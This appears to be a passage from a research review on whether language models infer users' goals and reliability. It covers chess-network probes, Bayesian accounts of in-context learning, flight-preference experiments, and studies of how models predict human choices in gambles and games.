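They first trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once (a "fork") or whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were about 96% accurate on average at every rating setting, where guessing would give 50%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore encodes these concepts almost equally well whether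 it is predicting a beginner's moves or an expert's.

Next, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into a score for each move. They did this separately for 71 concepts, using the best move as the correct answer. For ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The first figure is low because they had selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating. In the highest band they report, 1800 to 1999, the share rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%. The earlier layers had not changed, so the low-rating activations must already have contained much of the information needed to find the best move.

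To test whether the retraining had simply taught the output layer to play better chess, Jiao and colleagues retrained it using only activations from the highest rating setting. It still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. They also found that a layer retrained for one concept generally did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so it had not become better at chess overall. But this second result could also mean that the layer had learned narrow habits from the retraining. Many of the concepts concern a single square, so a layer retrained on poorly defended pieces on e5 may partly have learned to favour captures on e5. If so, the 82.8% could overstate how much information about the best move Maia-2 itself contained.

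In a further experiment without retraining, Jiao and colleagues split the activations into thousands of separate features and amplified those most closely associated with the relevant concept. Best-move accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, while the accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point. This recovery is smaller, but it is stronger evidence that the information was present and had too little influence, because the original output layer produced it.

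These results suggest that Maia-2 retains the same information about the board at different ratings, but changes how much that information affects the move. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is the only way the rating affects its predictions, and their concepts describe only the current board, not plans several moves long. In earlier probes, Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 encoded simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen, about equally well at all ratings, but encoded Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better as the rating rose. Broader judgements may therefore get worse when the network simulates a beginner.

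Work on its successor, Maia-3, suggests a related mechanism. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500 in steps. At each step, he disabled the network's 128 attention heads, which carry information between squares, one at a time to measure each head's effect on a given move. As the rating rose, the influence shifted towards later layers, by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks in a network with eight layers. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. Blunders showed a smaller shift in the same direction even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so the shift doesn't merely reflect growing confidence in good moves. Litman measured influence on the move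 rather than what the network encodes, but his results fit the idea that specialised processing affects the move less at a low rating.

A network like Maia-2 can predict a beginner's blunder while still encoding the threat that the beginner missed. It therefore has some of what it would need to infer a player's intent despite a mistake, although its training rewards it only for predicting the blunder.

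### What a rating leaves out

Maia-2 receives the player's rating as input, so it does not have to infer it. The study by Jiao and colleagues therefore shows how a network can use a behaviour type, while Karvonen's shows that a network can learn to estimate one. Neither shows a single network estimating a player's skill from the moves while retaining knowledge the player lacks. Karvonen's random-start games come close, because the model played far below its ability in them.

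Human error also varies in many more ways than a single skill scale can capture, even within chess. The network in *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) receives the players' ratings, the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. Adding the earlier moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the time information raised it by another 2.4. Both gains held in all 11 rating bands, so time pressure affects strong players too. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, likewise found that showing the network the previous seven positions helped substantially, but showing it more did not. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, against 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. Earlier moves also reveal a player's plan, so it is unclear how much of their benefit comes from learning about the player's errors.

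Players with the same rating also differ. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) report in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that models based on skill level fail to reproduce the behaviour of particular champions. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that matches a new player to one of a set of "prototype" players whose style the network has already learned. Such matching is closer to inferring a behaviour type in the broad sense, but it covers only ways of playing chess. Both players can see the whole board, so a bad move rarely comes from being misinformed. Chess also has no obvious counterpart to the smoker who wants to quit.

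The biggest difference between chess and interpreting a request is that a chess player's goal is normally known. If everyone is trying to win, a bad move is evidence of low skill, haste or a slip, and an observer can estimate these without asking what the player wanted. If the goal is in doubt, someone could also explain Garry Kasparov's losing moves by supposing that he wanted to lose. With the contradictory sorting request, the assistant knew neither the user's goal nor how reliable the user was.

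## Is in-context learning Bayesian inference?

An assistant's weights don't change during a conversation, so it has to estimate the user's goal and reliability through in-context learning. In the sorting example, Bayes' rule raised the probability that the user was confused from 30% to 88% after one contradictory message. Researchers disagree about whether language models revise their predictions in a similar way. They have mostly tested this with coin flips, lists of names, choices between flights and other material simpler than a user's requests.

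### Text as a mixture of concepts

The best-known argument that in-context learning is Bayesian is in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Its example is a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to continue lists of examples.

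Xie and colleagues explain this with a simple model of where text comes from. Each document starts with the random choice of a latent concept, which is roughly its subject and format. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token at each step. To predict the next token well, a network has to work out which concept lies behind the text so far. An ideal network's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

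$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The formula has the same form as Kang and colleagues' formula for writers, with a concept in place of the writer's state.

Suppose, for example, that sentences opening with a name and "was" appear only in lists of nationalities and in career profiles, and that career profiles are nine times as common as lists. Suppose also that the word after "was" is a nationality 80% of the time in lists and 20% of the time in career profiles. Each example that gives a nationality then multiplies the odds in favour of a list by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

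| Nationality examples so far | Probability that the text is a list | Probability that the next word is a nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |

The last column approaches 80% as the career profile's weight in the average approaches zero. In general, *n* examples multiply the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Here *r* is −log 4, or about −1.39. As long as *r* stays below zero for every wrong concept, the posterior concentrates on the right one.

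Prompts complicate this because they don't look like ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal network still reaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. They also trained small networks on artificial text built this way. The networks learned in context, and did better with more examples and longer ones. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

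We can apply the theory to users by treating a user's goal and behaviour type as the concept. The theory assumes that the network fits its training text perfectly, which real networks don't, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training text. The Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" concepts that the model acquired in pretraining. On this account, a model can infer that a user mixes up "ascending" and "descending" only if it learned in pretraining that a user might do so.

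### Belief states inside small transformers

A language model never gets to see the hidden causes of its training text, so it isn't obvious that it would learn to estimate them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with data from hidden Markov models small enough to analyse exactly. For each sequence, they calculated the belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. If η(*i*) is the probability of state *i* before token *x* arrives, the new probability of state *j* is

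$$\eta'(j) \propto \sum_i \eta(i)\; P(x, j \mid i)$$

where *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that the process produces *x* and moves to *j* when it is in state *i*.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds to 0 and 1 for the next digit, but they know different things about the digits after that. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next digit could treat the two cases alike.

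Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different process with three hidden states. The belief states for this process can be drawn as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, and it still worked on new data when fitted to only 20% of the cases. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map was not simply forcing the activations into the expected shape.

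They also trained a network on a process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Training for next-token prediction can therefore give a network an estimate of a hidden state that contains more information than its prediction of the next token. But each network learned only one tiny process, and a linear map, like any probe, can't show whether the network used the estimate.

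### Familiar cases and new ones

A network can follow Bayes' rule but apply it to the wrong set of possibilities. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks drawn from a broad family. In one version, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The paper compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. For the "memorizing" predictor, the possibilities are only the urns that appeared in training, while for the "generalizing" predictor they are all possible mixes.

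Suppose each training urn was either 90% red or 10% red, and the prompt shows seven red balls and three blue. Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they give different chances that the next ball is red. The memorizing predictor is almost certain that it faces a 90% red urn, so it gives 90%. The generalizing predictor starts with all mixes equally likely, so it gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%.

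The transformers behaved like one predictor, the other, or a mixture of the two. Training on more urns made them generalize. With an intermediate number of urns, they generalized at first, then shifted towards memorizing as training continued. The same happened in two other kinds of task. Without looking at the weights, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly using a formula that weighs how well each predictor fits the training data against how complex it is.

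An assistant that used the memorizing strategy would match each user to the most similar type it already knew. One that generalized could learn that a particular user is careful about everything except one word. Web text comes from a wide variety of people, so it should favour generalizing if these results carry over. But the transformers in the experiments were small, and each learned only one kind of task.

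### The martingale test

The experiments with small transformers show that such networks can learn to behave in a Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that actual language models don't. Their test applies to exchangeable data, meaning observations whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. A Bayesian predictor of such data must have the martingale property:

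$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \geq 1$$

After seeing *n* coin flips, a model doing Bayesian inference must give the same probability to heads on the next flip as to heads on the hundredth flip from now. To test this, Falck and colleagues had a model generate many continuations of the sequence. The model's own output contains no new evidence, so its predictions should not drift on average.

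The generalizing predictor passes. After seven red balls and three blue, it predicts red with probability 2/3. If it generates a red ball, its next prediction rises to 9/13, and if it generates a blue one, the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, which is 2/3 again.

Falck and colleagues use an example to show why a violation matters. A drug company is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the results for the other 50. If the model's predictions drift, the forecast for patient 51 depends on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

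They ran three experiments on models from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to GPT-4, though not every model took part in each.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 | 25 or 100 | Mostly passed over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception; frequent violations over 100 |
| Numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
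| Patients described in words, with a disease that is likelier given a symptom | 80 | 40 | Violations by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank as fast as it should with more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few flips.

Small errors can account for some of the violations. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues kept the runs short for this reason. GPT-4's failures over 25 flips are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian inference than the failures over 100. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the cause, since the older GPT-3 did better on coin flips.

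The test also fits conversations less well than coin flips, because a good observer of a conversation should sometimes be sensitive to order. A user who misuses a term and later gets it right has perhaps learned it, while the reverse order perhaps means the user has become careless.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, because their predictions change when the same examples arrive in a different order. But they argue that the important question is how much accuracy this costs. Let *b* be the Bayesian prediction, *q* the model's prediction for one order of the examples, and *q̄* its average prediction over all orders. Then

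$$\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \geq 0$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the penalty for predicting with *q* when *b* is correct. *J* is the part of the penalty that comes from relying on a single order.

The total penalty was small in their tests. After 256 examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 0.020 bits per prediction on sequences of two symbols and 0.039 on sequences of four. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 and 0.022. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any symbol's probability from falling too close to zero.

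However, a small mean penalty can hide a large effect of order. Suppose the correct probability is 70%, and the model gives 60% for one order and 80% for another. The average is correct, and the mean penalty is only about 0.036 bits, similar to the measured penalties. But a 20-point difference could decide whether an assistant acts or asks a question first. A user sends messages in only one order, so being right on average across orders doesn't help the assistant.

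After 256 examples, a predictor that counts symbols gives nearly the same answers as a Bayesian one, so short sequences are more informative. After four examples with two symbols, the order-averaged predictions of the smaller Qwen model were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies. The model also didn't give unseen symbols a probability of zero, as a pure counter would.

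Chlon and colleagues also took the component of the model's activations that encodes the counts in one sequence and inserted it while the model was processing another. This restored 85 to 88% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two sequences, while random components restored none of it. The model therefore uses a running summary of the evidence. Requiring an approximate reasoner to ignore order entirely is too strict, and on simple sequences these models come close to Bayesian predictions, but those sequences involve no person with goals.

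### Learning a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) studies a task closer to the problem an assistant faces. A model plays a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

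Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features, where a negative weight means a preference for low values. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. The researchers scale each feature from 0 to 1, and the user always takes the flight with the highest weighted sum. For example, someone with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration gives a cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.9) a score of −0.65 and a fast, expensive one (price 0.7, duration 0.1) a score of −0.75, so they take the slow flight.

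The "Bayesian Assistant", a program used as the standard of comparison, starts with all 624 users equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends a flight using the average weights of those who remain. On new sets of flights, it predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

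Most language models learned little from the extra rounds. Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) stayed at 37%, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%. Some larger models improved more. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) rose from 45% to 58%, a larger gain than that of people who played the assistant, who went from 39% to 47%. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason in words would respond to their methods. But *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark, BayesBench, as evidence that language models often fail at this kind of reasoning without special training.

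A model can score low even if it has inferred the user's preferences. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate those preferences on a scale and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. When they instead told Gemma what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred, its own recommendations hardly improved. Gemma seems to have had trouble both inferring preferences and applying them. Its recommendations didn't improve with thirty rounds, step-by-step prompting or a purely numerical format either.

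Further training did help. Qiu and colleagues trained some copies of three smaller models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. They trained other copies to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
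|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses works better than training on the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong, because the guesses always follow from the evidence. In the early rounds, the evidence often doesn't settle which flight the user wants, so the right answer can look arbitrary to the model. Random mistakes don't have the same benefit. When the researchers replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also did better at recommending hotels and real products from a web shop, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a rule about flights.

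### What training on Bayesian guesses changes inside a model

Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the "Bayes accuracy" of the three versions of Gemma 2 9B, which is how often each recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant, whether or not the user wants it. The version trained on the Assistant's guesses scored 0.84 and the version trained on true answers 0.69, while the untrained one was close to the one-third expected from guessing. The errors of the version trained on the Assistant's guesses also followed the Assistant's ranking more closely. When its recommendation differed from the Assistant's, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Assistant's last choice 17%. For the version trained on true answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

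Probes could recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but almost nothing from the untrained version. The estimates from the Bayesian-trained version were closer to the Assistant's.

To test whether the models use these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues blended in activations typical of conversations with a strong preference, such as for long flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the Assistant's would have. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this test. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77 and the version trained on true answers scored 0.52. Random edits barely affected the recommendations. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to work, so the estimate is not stored in any one place.

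The version trained on true answers therefore holds information that it doesn't fully use. When Tsvilodub and colleagues put the estimates decoded from it into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight, Bayes accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The same procedure raised the Bayesian-trained version only from 0.84 to 0.86. The Bayesian-trained version comes close to passing all three tests for implicit modelling, but it models only preferences and needed special training to do so.

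### Travellers who make mistakes

The simulated users have different preferences, but each always picks the best flight by their own standards. The task therefore tests whether a model can infer preferences but not behaviour types. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a rationality parameter β, but it describes how sharply the assistant favours its best recommendation rather than how reliably the user chooses.

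Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Every assistant, including the Bayesian one, was much less accurate with these people than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because their predictions already reflected common preferences, such as for cheap flights, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The Bayesian-trained models did improve, and they predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from.

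This last result has a simpler explanation than an allowance for human error. The Assistant permanently rules out a user's true preferences after a single slip. If people slip 10% of the time, this will happen to 41% of them within five rounds. A network that only approximately imitates the Assistant may avoid ruling out the true preferences completely, even if it doesn't represent error at all. In simulations where users sometimes chose the wrong flight, the Bayesian-trained Gemma likewise beat the Assistant when the error rate was between 10% and 60%. A fairer comparison would be with a Bayesian program that expects occasional slips.

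Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their models on conversations in which one or three of the user's choices were random. The Bayesian-trained model agreed with the Assistant about as often as before when one choice was random, but significantly less often when three were. But the Assistant is a poor standard for comparison, because its own accuracy in predicting what the user wants fell from 81% to 68% with one random choice and to 42% with three, so agreeing with it doesn't show that a model has recognised the random choices as mistakes.

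A test of behaviour types would need travellers who differ in how often they slip. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to care only about price or only about speed. Half of travellers are careful and slip 5% of the time, and the other half are careless and slip 40% of the time. Over four rounds, this traveller takes the cheap flight three times and the fast one once. The Bayesian Assistant's rule would exclude both preferences. An observer who knows only the average slip rate of 22.5% would put the probability that the traveller cares about price at 92%. An observer who also estimates the type would put it at 77%. The mixed choices make it 74% likely that the traveller is careless, and a careless traveller's choices are weaker evidence of what they want.

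## What language models assume about human decisions

The simulated travellers in the flight experiments made either no mistakes or only random ones. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and psychologists have recorded thousands of their decisions in experiments where simple arithmetic shows which option pays more. Liu and colleagues used such records to test five models from 2024 on predicting what people will choose (forward prediction) and inferring someone's preferences from a choice (inverse inference). They conclude that language models assume people are more rational than they really are. Their evidence is fairly good for forward prediction but weak for inverse inference.

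### Predicting choices between gambles

A typical problem offers a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 10 dollars. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options here are worth 5 dollars. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average should always take the option with the higher expected value. People depart from this rule in regular ways. They gamble on a small chance of a large gain but play safe when a gain is likely, and they do the reverse with losses.

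Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems from a dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. The models predicted which gamble a person would choose, answering either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how strongly the step-by-step predictions correlate with people's real choices and with the expected-value rule.

| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
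|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's own choices correlate only 0.48 with the rule, so GPT-4o expected them to follow it far more closely than they do.

The answer format explains little of this. Naming a single gamble makes a model look more extreme than a crowd, because if 60% of people take gamble A, the best guess for each person is A. But Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would take each gamble, and GPT-4o's percentages still correlated 0.85 with the rule and only 0.58 with people's choices.

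Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but no closer to people's choices. GPT-4o's correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, and its correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers to infer its model of how people decide. The best-fitting theory described someone who usually treats probabilities correctly but occasionally ignores them. Real people do neither consistently, since they also distort probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo's answers did seem to reflect, correctly, that people do not value money in strict proportion to its amount.

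The table also contains some evidence in the models' favour. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with people's choices, compared with 0.48 for the expected-value rule. Where GPT-4o departed from the rule, it therefore tended to depart in the same direction as people, though it predicted too few of their departures. The three correlations imply that its predictions and people's choices still correlate at about 0.55 after controlling for the rule.

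### A stated goal, and a monkey

The prompts may have made the models' predictions more rational. Liu and colleagues told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which may lead a model to work out what would best serve that goal instead of predicting what people tend to do. The people in the human data may not have had that goal. Someone who takes the certain 5 dollars over a gamble with a slightly higher expected value may have miscalculated or may prefer to avoid risk, and the dataset cannot show which.

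The expected-value rule is also not quite rational for these participants, because they received 10% of any winnings as a bonus but paid nothing for a loss. A coin toss between winning and losing 10 dollars has an expected value of zero, but it would earn a participant 50 cents on average.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age. The monkey predictions matched real people's choices better than the predictions about people did, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55. Simply making the predictions more random would have lowered both correlations.

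This suggests that GPT-4o had some knowledge of how people choose but did not apply it to people. If so, the cause that Liu and colleagues suggest, a shortage of errors in edited training text, can't be the whole explanation. But the knowledge may be crude, since a simple rule such as "take the safe option" could describe monkeys and people equally well in many of these problems. The improvement also disappeared when GPT-4o answered immediately.

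### Inferring preferences from choices

To test inverse inference, Liu and colleagues reused an experiment published in 2017 by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of coloured candy. Each chosen bag contained a candy of one particular colour, such as black, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked that colour. For example, taking a single black candy over a bag of four other colours is strong evidence, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. In a second version, the bags contained electric shocks, so the chooser was trying to avoid the contents.

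Jern and his co-authors compared the rankings with those of a rational model, which applies Bayes' rule to the choices. For candy, the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.98. The researchers took this as evidence that people interpret others' choices as almost perfectly rational.

GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each language model compare all 1,081 pairs of choices instead. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for candy correlated 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the rational model's. For shocks, the correlations fell to 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the rational models. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.65 for candy and 0.51 for shocks.

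The researchers conclude that language models, like people, wrongly assume that others act rationally. They add that this may be why the models' behaviour seems human-like to people.

However, the rational model in this experiment uses the noisy-rational rule with β = 1, under which mistakes are common. Close agreement with this model is therefore weak evidence that anyone assumes perfect rationality.

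Rankings are also weak evidence of how reliable an observer thinks people are. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 3 units to the chooser, with equal probability. She takes a black candy over a red one in one choice, and over a bag with a red and a blue one in another. The table gives the probability that black is worth 3 units to her, for observers who assume different values of β.

| Assumed reliability | After black over red | After black over red and blue together |
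|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 55% | 56% |
| β = 1 | 69% | 78% |
| β = 5 | 75% | 99% |

All three observers rank the second choice as stronger evidence, even though one regards the chooser as nearly random and another as nearly infallible. To tell the observers apart, experimenters would have to ask how confident each one is.

A more basic problem is that the task contains no clear mistakes like that of the user who asks for "descending" order with the oldest on top. A model could therefore do well whether it recognises mistakes or takes every choice at face value. The scoring also doesn't use the choosers' true preferences, so a high score means that a model agrees with other observers, not that it has worked out what the chooser wanted.

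The same reservation applies to the finding about people. Observers in Evans and colleagues' experiment readily inferred temptation when they knew that a diner usually chose the vegetarian café. People may assume rationality by default and abandon the assumption when they have a reason to. Liu and colleagues do cite more direct evidence that people overestimate how rational others are. David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be less risk-averse and less risk-seeking than they really are.

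### Newer models' own choices

Research on models from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined which gambles the models choose for themselves. Those choices are at best indirect evidence of what the models expect people to choose.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people on the same gambles. For leading models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between their choices and the expected-value rule was between 0.86 and 1. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to break the rule. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main reason the models differ.

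Models without such training were less rational, but still not very human-like. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most human-like of the leading models, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people. These conversational models were also more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the wording mentioned gains or losses. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, all the leading models became more human-like. Stated probabilities may prompt models to calculate. If so, experiments with gambles could exaggerate how rational models are in everyday situations, where nobody states the odds.

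A prompt can make a model act out a human bias, but the model may exaggerate it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, to feel afraid. Fearful people gamble less, but the model stopped gambling entirely, even when the prompt called for only mild fear. Altering its activations produced more moderate shifts that still depended on the odds, though the effects were less reliable. Playing a frightened person is closer to predicting people than making one's own choices is, and an assistant that overestimated the effect of fear this much would misjudge what a nervous investor wants.

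A model may reproduce a human tendency without reproducing its cause. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Cues that suggested a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine purchase more than doubled the average model's rate of premium choices. Such cues also push people toward premium products and, according to the theory the researchers tested, do so by making people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these two changes, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both. A model that predicted people's choices the way it makes its own might be right about what the average shopper chooses but wrong about how that shopper would react to a higher price.

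### Guessing what other players will do

To choose a good move in a game against people, a player has to predict what they will do. In the "beauty contest" game, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out and picks 33, the best guess is 22. Further steps of this reasoning lead toward zero, which players choose if they are all perfectly rational and know it. Game theorists describe players by how many of these steps, or levels, they take.

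People's first guesses average about 37. Teo (2026) cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reporting that leading models guessed about 18 in similar games. A model that is trying to win should guess 18 only if it expects the others to average 27. Against real people, it should guess about 25. These models therefore seem to have overestimated how far people reason ahead. They may instead have made no prediction and been drawn towards the textbook answer of zero.

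Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each behaved like a player with a fixed depth of reasoning that depended on its size. In a second game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot, which pays out to everyone. People usually start by giving about half and give less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the models did not revise their beliefs about the other players.

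An assistant with this flaw would keep its first estimate of a user's reliability, whatever the user did next. But steady contributions might also come from a habit of generosity, and Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models. The Qwen models kept cooperating even in the last round, when a selfish player has no reason to. The models in a 2026 benchmark that Teo cites stopped cooperating then.

In a second paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo proposes that language models reproduce the rational part of human play but leave out people's systematic departures from rationality. The evidence the paper collects doesn't fit this very well. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a rational selfish player never cooperates, the older model GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The hypothesis fits newer reasoning models better, at least when they choose between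 gambles.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well recent models predict people and how well they play against people. The models saw a person's earlier moves in economic games and predicted the next one on a scale from 0 to 100. They also played the beauty contest game against recorded human players.

| Model | Average error in predicting people | Beauty contests won |
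|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.7 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.1 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0 | 10% |

GPT-4.1, the only one of these models that does not reason before answering, did better on both measures than OpenAI's two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted people's decisions slightly less accurately than the much smaller Qwen3-4B (21.7). Reasoning may lead a model to work out the best move and predict that people will play it, when they often don't. This doesn't always happen, since Claude Opus 5 also reasons and made the best predictions of the 20 models Huang and colleagues tested.

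In these games, errors are hard to tell apart from preferences, because a player who gives tokens away may be generous or confused. Errors are easier to identify in the beauty contest, since presumably every player wants to win.

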